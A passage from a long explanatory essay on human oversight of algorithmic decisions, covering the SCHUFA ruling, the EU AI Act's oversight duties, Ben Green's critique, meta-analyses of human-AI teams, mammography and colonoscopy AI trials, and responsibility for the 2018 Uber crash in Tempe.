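The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that, in almost every case, a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The woman would then have to ask the lender how the score worked, which the lender did not know, while SCHUFA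 would have had no duty to tell her.

This comes close to an accountability gap. The court addressed this by looking at how much the score influences the result, regardless of who signs the letter. It did not say how much influence is enough. Dane County's commissioners imposed bail in only about half of the cases in which the PSA recommended it, so they would probably fall below the threshold if European law applied to them. An insurer whose staff had to stay within 1 per cent of a prediction would probably exceed it.

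### The AI Act's duties

Article 22 of the GDPR mainly covers decisions made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 specifies in more detail what a human overseer must be able to do. Its oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many programs used in credit scoring, recruitment, public benefits, policing and the courts.

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term used in the article, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

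Article 26 of the Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. An investigator could use those logs to find out how often reviewers disagreed with the system, if the provider designed it to record that.

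The division of duties is sensible, because the provider controls the design of the screen and the deployer decides how many cases each employee reviews. But the duty on automation bias is fairly weak, because a provider could put a warning in the manual and argue that users were now aware of the problem. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and prompts to verify its instructions made no significant difference to their errors. To prevent such errors, the provider would have to change the design, for example by having reviewers record their own view before the recommendation appears.

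Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. As The National Law Review reported that month, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until those dates, no court or regulator can enforce Articles 14 and 26 against these systems, so there is no case law on what "effectively" means.

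### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does, some emphasised that officials must be free to override the algorithm, and others required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that nearly all of them assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggested they cannot.

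In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted reoffending more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. Studies of officials found that they often overrode algorithms, and that doing so frequently made decisions worse. Letting officials override algorithms therefore did not ensure that they would do so in the right cases.

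Green also argues, more seriously, that oversight policies can do harm even when the reviewer does not. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can promise that a person will check every decision, which makes the algorithm seem acceptable and draws attention away from whether the agency should use it. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the reviewer, who may have had little control over the system. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Wilson and colleagues quote Green's complaint that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result", and they call it "humanwashing" to reassure people with phrases such as "human in the loop".

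Green proposed replacing human oversight with what he called institutional oversight, which has two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify using one for the decision at all. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it must produce evidence that they can do what the plan requires.
2. The public must then be able to examine this justification, and a democratic process must approve it before the agency can go ahead.

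This moves the main burden from the official who signs a decision to the agency that chose the program, and makes the agency answer for that choice before anyone is harmed. In the lung cancer example, the health ministry would have to explain why no second test was necessary.

Dane County did part of what Green recommends, although it never presented its trial that way. It found researchers to test the combination of commissioner and score, and a public body heard the results. But the county decided to introduce the PSA before the test and extended its use before the results were in. Under Green's proposal, the council would have needed evidence first. The trial also took about six and a half years from the first randomised case to the final report, long enough for an agency to have replaced its software several times. Smaller agencies may have neither the cases nor the money to run their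 own trial.

### What a reviewer can still offer

The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. The screeners caught errors that nobody had planned for and that full automation would have passed on to families. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should strengthen people's ability to catch mistakes, because technical faults are always possible. Green could answer that nobody knew the screeners would succeed until a fault occurred, which is why he wants evidence beforehand. The two positions are compatible, because agencies can create the conditions in which review works and also be required to prove that they have done so.

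Reviewers may also have local knowledge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make better use of information it lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which did not predict future misconduct particularly well. The group is small, but the results suggest that extra information helps only reviewers who know which parts of it matter. Courts could use such findings to tell judges which of their reasons for overriding the algorithm tend to be good ones.

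A person can also listen to an objection. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because a program has combined her income with that of someone who shares her name. An official can look at her bank statements, see the mistake and restore the payments. The official can do this without being better than the program on average or monitoring thousands of correct decisions for a rare mistake. The woman supplies the evidence and has a strong reason to find the error. That makes review after a complaint a more promising use of human judgement than routine approval of every case.

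Appeal works only if people know about the decision and can afford to fight it, and the alleged appeal rate in the nH Predict case suggests that this may be rare. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the related criticism that research on oversight usually focuses on whether the judge or caseworker exercises good judgement, and pays less attention to whether the affected person can understand and question the decision.

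Naming an official gives the person affected someone to ask, but this helps only if the official can answer or make someone else answer. An agency could make that more likely by naming both the caseworker who applied the result and the manager responsible for the program.

### Requirements for effective oversight, and how to test them

In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from a system. On this definition, an organisation must choose people for the role, train them and give them time, because somebody's presence alone does not show that oversight is effective.

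The framework distinguishes three levels of effectiveness, from least to most demanding. At the first, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, she detects inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The third is complementarity, which depends on her intervening when outputs are wrong and leaving them alone when they are right. Allegheny's screeners reached the second level for risks that the tool underestimated. Dane County's commissioners did not reach the third with the PSA, because they did no better with it than without it.

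Gaube and colleagues also recommend more than one layer of oversight. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may miss a pattern. An Allegheny screener might correct a family's score without realising that the same query was failing across the county. A developer watching the totals could notice that a field had suddenly filled with zeros, and a compliance officer could order a repair. In the nH Predict case, compliance officers could compare how often each manager's staff departed from the prediction, and ask why one team never did.

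Regulators could use documents to check some of this, such as reviewers' training, job descriptions and the time allowed for each case. But they would need something closer to an experiment to find out whether reviewers catch errors. The field studies suggest two designs.

One way to test human review is to withhold the program's output at random, as Dane County did, and compare decisions made with and without it. This measures whether the program improves the reviewer's decisions. It does not show directly whether the reviewer catches the program's errors, and the result may depend on which reviewers take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how the measured effect changes when different judges receive different shares of the scored cases. An agency that tests only its most conscientious reviewers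 may therefore get a result that does not hold for the others.

Repeat cases cause another difficulty. According to *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024), an extended Dane County dataset covers 4,445 people, 968 of whom had at least two cases. Clerks randomised by case, so a commissioner might see the PSA for someone's first arrest but not the second, even though the first decision could have influenced whether there was a second arrest. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties that kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest. The Utah judges also decided from paper files without a hearing, so the researchers could examine everything the judges had seen. This made the experiment cleaner but gave the judges less independent information than the Dane County commissioners had.

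The other design is to plant errors. Skitka did this deliberately, and the Allegheny fault had the same effect by accident. Suppose an inspector gives a reviewer 50 wrong outputs and 50 right ones, mixed together. The reviewer corrects 30 of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 3 of the right ones. These are 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 6 per cent of the right ones, so she is ten times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. By the accuracy formula for a person checking a machine, her checking raises accuracy if the program is right 90 per cent of the time, because the ratio has to exceed only 9. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, and her checking would lower accuracy.

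A test of that size would not settle the matter, because three mistakes in 50 are consistent with a true rate of wrong overrides anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. The inspector would need several hundred correct outputs to be reasonably sure. She would also have to include errors about as often as they occur in ordinary work. A reviewer who may normally see a hundred correct outputs in a row will soon become suspicious if half the outputs in the test are wrong.

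Planting errors in live cases is dangerous because a missed error could leave a child at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial of this kind would have been unethical, and that screeners might behave differently with hypothetical calls than with real ones. An agency could reduce the danger by holding each altered case until a second official had restored the correct output, but urgent decisions can't wait for that. It could also test screeners on old cases with known outcomes. The AI Act does not explicitly require either test, so how much such evidence a company must produce will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively" once the duties apply.

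## 2019 to 2026: whether people with AI decide better than either alone

The Dane County trial compared commissioners who had a risk score with commissioners who did not. Most experiments on people and AI have the same design, and on average they find that people do better with a program than without. Some experiments also test the program alone, and their results are much less favourable to cooperation.

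### Three comparisons

A researcher can compare a person using a program with an unaided person, with the program alone, or with whichever of those two does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments that show how much the choice of comparison matters. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or identified birds in pictures. The interface and the program's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

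| Task | Person alone | Program alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |

With the birds, people and the program together did better than either alone, which is called complementarity. Compared with unaided people, the program looks more useful for hotel reviews, but a website would have gained another four points by removing the people who checked its reviews and using the program alone.

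When the law requires a person to decide, the right comparison is between a person using the program and a person deciding unaided. A county that must have a commissioner set bail needs to know only whether the program's score helps her decide better. Comparing the person and program together with the program alone shows whether involving the person is worthwhile. The strictest test compares the pair with whichever of them does better alone, and this is the test most people have in mind when they say that people and computers complement each other.

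That strict test is slightly unfair to the pair. Researchers learn whether the person or the program was better only after the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. Luck also tends to inflate the better score a little. Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth including even if the program is more accurate on average.

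### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for the person alone, the system alone and both together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which described 106 experiments and allowed 370 comparisons. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' g:

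g = (average of the pair − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

They also applied a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of unaided people.

| Baseline and type of experiment | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
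| Better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Better of the two, choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Better of the two, creating text or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Better of the two, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Better of the two, where researchers divided the task in advance | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |

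On average, the pairs clearly beat unaided people but fell short of the better of the two, as in the invented emergency department.

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, adding the AI improved their results, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a program. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Someone who is better than the program can ignore it without doing worse, so any good advice she takes improves her result, while someone who is worse would have to give up many of her own answers just to match it.

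People also did better with AI when creating something than when choosing between options. The researchers think this is because a text or picture includes routine parts that a machine can fill in. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and the average effect in those 34 could still be zero. The evidence that people with AI do better creative work than either alone is therefore weak.

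The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace. When people working with AI were compared with the better of the two alone, almost 98 per cent of the variation in results came from something other than sampling error, such as differences in tasks, people or programs. The review may overstate the gain over unaided people, because the data showed signs that journals favour studies that find a gain. It left out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone.

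A more important limitation is that researchers had mostly tested one arrangement, in which the person and the system each worked out a complete answer and the person usually chose between them. Licklider and Engelbart had proposed dividing the work instead. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance, and the confidence interval in the last row of the table is too wide to support a firm conclusion about them. The average of −0.23 is good evidence against having a person pick between her own answer and a machine's, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of cooperation.

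### The same question for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review made predictions rather than generating text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies. They found 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons with unaided people, and the average gain from working with AI was 0.53. Compared with the better of the person alone or the AI alone, the average was −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Without eight unusual experiments, the average was still negative, at −0.20.

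Of the 451 experiments in the update, only 54 also measured the AI alone. The rest, about seven out of eight, can show whether people work better with an AI assistant, but not whether the AI would have done better on its own.

Experiments that divided the work between person and AI had better results against both baselines than the rest. This is encouraging for designers who prefer division to approval, but the evidence is tentative. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so the p-value of 0.031 for division against the better of person or AI alone could easily have arisen by chance. These experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways, and their better results do not necessarily mean that the pairs outperformed the better of the two.

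People and AI also worked together to produce the update. AI agents searched for papers, selected which to include and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked further samples. The model's decisions matched 90 per cent of the agents' decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks small and say larger independent audits are needed. They also state that they take full responsibility for the paper, though they may never have seen the study behind a given mistake.

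### Explanations, and making people think first

If people are bad at telling a program's right answers from its wrong ones, designers can try to give them better grounds for judging. In the 1980s, Woods had hoped explanations would help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations on three sets of problems. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, which left room for each to correct the other.

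People achieved complementarity with the AI, but explanations did not increase it. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they overrode fewer of its correct recommendations but also caught fewer of its errors.

This may explain why earlier studies had been more positive about explanations. Bansal and colleagues note that explanations had improved results only where the AI alone beat both the person and the pair. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores, so higher scores don't show whether an explanation informed people or merely persuaded them.

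In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they can accept a program's recommendation, for example by having them give their own answer first. People who used these designs relied on wrong recommendations significantly less often than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation.

However, people tended to trust and like a design less the better it made them perform. A hospital that chose a design based on its doctors' preferences might therefore pick the one that protects patients least. The designs also helped some participants much more than others. Those who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, benefited most. Those who scored low gained less, although they probably needed the help more.

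Neither study covers explanations that a language model writes for a doctor. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations on average, but in *AutoAnalysis* people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats of explanation from GPT-4 and attributes differences in physicians' accuracy to the format. A written argument may give a doctor more to check than a confidence score does, or it may simply be more persuasive, and either could raise average accuracy. To tell these apart, researchers need to report how people responded to wrong advice and right advice separately, as Bansal and colleagues did.

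### Mammography in Sweden

The best evidence that cooperation between people and AI works outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists read hundreds of mammogram images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Many countries have two radiologists read each mammogram independently so that they miss fewer cancers, and many have too few radiologists.

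The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether a program could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The program gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

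*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means roughly one reading each for 90 women and two each for the other ten, or 110 readings instead of 200. This accounts for nearly all of the 44 per cent fall in workload that the trial measured.

Radiologists working with the program also found more cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In that analysis, 1.5 per cent of women in each group had a false alarm.

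The trial also followed the women to count interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening does not help if radiologists also miss more of the dangerous ones. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if the rate rose by no more than 20 per cent. The data were consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, so AI-supported screening met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

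Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers that came to light, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 265 without, while about 82 and 93 more, respectively, appeared between screenings as interval cancers. The program therefore helped to find about 75 extra cancers, but only about 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing. Finding some of them early will have spared women harsher treatment later, but others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

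The result is still strong, because radiologists did little more than half the usual reading and no outcome the trial measured was clearly worse. Screening programmes in Germany and Denmark have reported similar gains, though they did not randomise women. Among 463,094 women in Germany, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and workload fell by a third.

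MASAI does not show complementarity, however, because it did not measure how the program would have done alone. It compared one or two radiologists using the program with two radiologists working without it. The radiologists using the program might have found more cancers because it marked the images, because they looked more closely at high-risk cases, or because the program was better than they were.

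How radiologists use the AI matters, because its marks on an image can also mislead them. Sánchez describes smaller reading experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when the AI had missed a cancer. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided this risk by keeping its radiologists unaware of the program's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the program acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, radiologists discussed the case even when neither had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading, but two radiologists still had to read each mammogram.

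### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested a much looser arrangement and got a very different result. They recruited 50 American physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 in training, and gave each an hour for up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The researchers scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their proposed next steps.

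Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case on average, compared with 565 for those without it, which was not a significant difference either. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, much higher than the doctors who had access to it.

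One possible reason is that the doctors did not know how to use the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* mentions that researchers at the time discussed inexperience with prompting as an explanation. A doctor who types "causes of painful swollen ankle" gets a general answer, while one who pastes in the whole case gets an opinion on the patient. Training might fix this, but doctors who already have a diagnosis in mind may also discount a suggestion that contradicts it, and better prompting would not change that.

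The 92 per cent does not show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor, because somebody had already examined these patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them down in order. On a ward, much of the difficulty is deciding what to ask and examine. As in chess, the person also had no information that the program lacked.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five written cases. Such questions often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored a little over six points higher than those with conventional sources. A model may help more with these decisions than with diagnosis because its answers can include options and risks the doctor had not considered, which she can add to her plan without giving up her own opinion. Taking its advice on a diagnosis may mean admitting that hers was wrong.

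Other doctors followed the model too readily. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Doctors who don't use a model's good advice and doctors who accept its bad advice are both failing to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a general instruction to trust the model more or less would not fix the problem.

The contrast between MASAI and the GPT-4 trial probably has several causes. In MASAI, the program's risk score determined how many radiologists read an examination, so it took effect without anyone having to agree with it. When the program marked a spot, a radiologist could judge it herself within seconds. For GPT-4 to change an answer, a doctor had to decide to consult it, describe the case, read a page of argument, and then change her mind. The MASAI outcome also carries more weight, since that trial counted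 cancers in 100,000 women and the GPT-4 trial marked written answers from 50 doctors. Together they suggest that a program helps more when it is built into the work than when it is left open in another window, though they do not prove that AI helps with images and fails with reasoning.

### Lost skill

These trials measured people while the program was running. Bainbridge had warned that operators would lose the skills they needed to take over, and the first sign of this in medicine came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge these doctors, called endoscopists, partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Programs that highlight suspicious spots on the screen can raise this rate. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which it rose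 from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

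Before doctors began using the AI program, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without the program, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The fall of six percentage points had a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

In the study, detection fell after the AI program arrived, but there are good reasons to doubt that lost skill was the cause. In January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier endoscopists may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took, and in more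 than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell furthest, as one would expect if chance had raised their rates in the first period.

Even with the program switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because exposure to it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse. That is possible, but a change in the patients would also have lowered the detection rates both with and without the program, and would explain the result without any loss of skill.

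Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. If the program did cause the decline, reduced attention seems a more likely explanation than lost skill. Endoscopists used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when the program is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. Inattention would be easier to reverse than lost skill, though a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

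In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors who stop practising one part of a task can pay more attention to others, such as inspecting more of the bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

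*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the numbers in the table are comparable within each row but not between countries.

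| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI. After they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from those before they used it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced endoscopists showed no clear gain or loss. Pedersen and colleagues report no sign of deskilling or of lasting improvement. But their estimate for the experienced group is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, so the study does not rule out a decline almost as large as the Polish one.

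A three-year study from Japan, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in endoscopists' performance when they worked without AI, and the better endoscopists improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but acknowledges that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the AI program. The editorial contrasts this result with a decline found in Poland, which it says occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". That must be a mistake, because the Polish study, by Budzyń's group, included only experienced ones.

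*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. The letter suggests that the program distracts endoscopists with tiny growths of little importance. If so, the detection rate, which counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, would rise while patients became less safe. But boxes around other spots would rarely make an experienced endoscopist overlook an invasive cancer. Okumura's group also did not randomise patients, so more of the seriously ill ones may have been examined without AI.

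The evidence therefore does not establish whether AI makes endoscopists worse. A trial could answer the question by randomly assigning endoscopists, and not just patients, to months with or without the program and then testing them all without it. Until someone runs one, recording both kinds of performance, as van de Sande advises, would take little effort and would at least reveal a decline.

### Which arrangements gained, and who could answer for them

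Cooperation worked well when the person was already better at the task than the program and used its advice selectively, as with the birds. It also worked well when the program had its own part of the job, such as sorting mammograms or sending a doubtful case for discussion. It worked badly when the program gave a complete answer that was usually better than the person's and the person made the final decision. Many policies on human oversight require this last arrangement, which becomes less favourable as programs improve.

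An organisation whose program is better than its staff can divide the work differently or let the program decide alone. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images at the time. Among 900 people, it identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. The organisation can also keep a person in charge for other reasons and accept somewhat worse results. Advocates of this option most often cite accountability, so it would be useful to know how much accountability the person provides.

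None of these studies reports measuring whether people could defend the decisions they made with AI. The two meta-analyses covered only task performance, and the medical trials recorded cancers, adenomas, scores and time taken. The GPT-4 trial came closest, because doctors had to write down the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and those reasons counted towards their score. But nobody questioned the doctors about their reasons, and an answer copied from GPT-4 would have earned the same score as one the doctor could defend.

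The MASAI trial shows what such a measure might cover. About 82 women in the AI group had a cancer that screening did not catch. Under the old arrangement, a woman could have asked two radiologists why they had both missed it. With AI, most women had a single reader, who can explain what she saw on the image but not why no second radiologist read it, because that depended on the program's score and the threshold the trial's designers had chosen. A full answer would require the radiologist, the score from the woman's examination, and someone who could defend the threshold. The trial's published outcomes do not include whether any of the 82 women could have got such an answer.

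With little extra work, researchers could compare arrangements on how often someone was able to explain a mistake, as well as on how often mistakes occurred. After an experiment, they could pick some of the wrong decisions, have a colleague or a patient question the people who made them, and check the answers against the record.

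## 2018 to 2026: who is blamed and who is held liable

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car owned by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop. Cameras and sensors recorded what she and the car each did, almost to the tenth of a second, so investigators and prosecutors had little doubt about the facts when they decided who was responsible for the death.

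### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

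The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay after such a detection because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake unnecessarily. During the delay, the car did not begin emergency braking or warn the operator. When the delay ended, the car was about 12 feet from impact. An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

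Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. It estimated that its brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

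While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. Her phone records indicated that she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, they said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

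The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at each operator. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance reward a few months earlier. Bainbridge had described the weakness of such monitoring jobs 35 years earlier.

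### Who had to answer for it

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen. She wrote the letter more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture.

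Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

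Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor barred it from continuing its tests in the state, and Fortune (2019) reported that it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. But a settlement does not require a company to explain anything in public. The NTSB examined Uber's decisions publicly, but it cannot punish anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, there was also no criminal trial at which someone from Uber might have had to defend the one-second delay.

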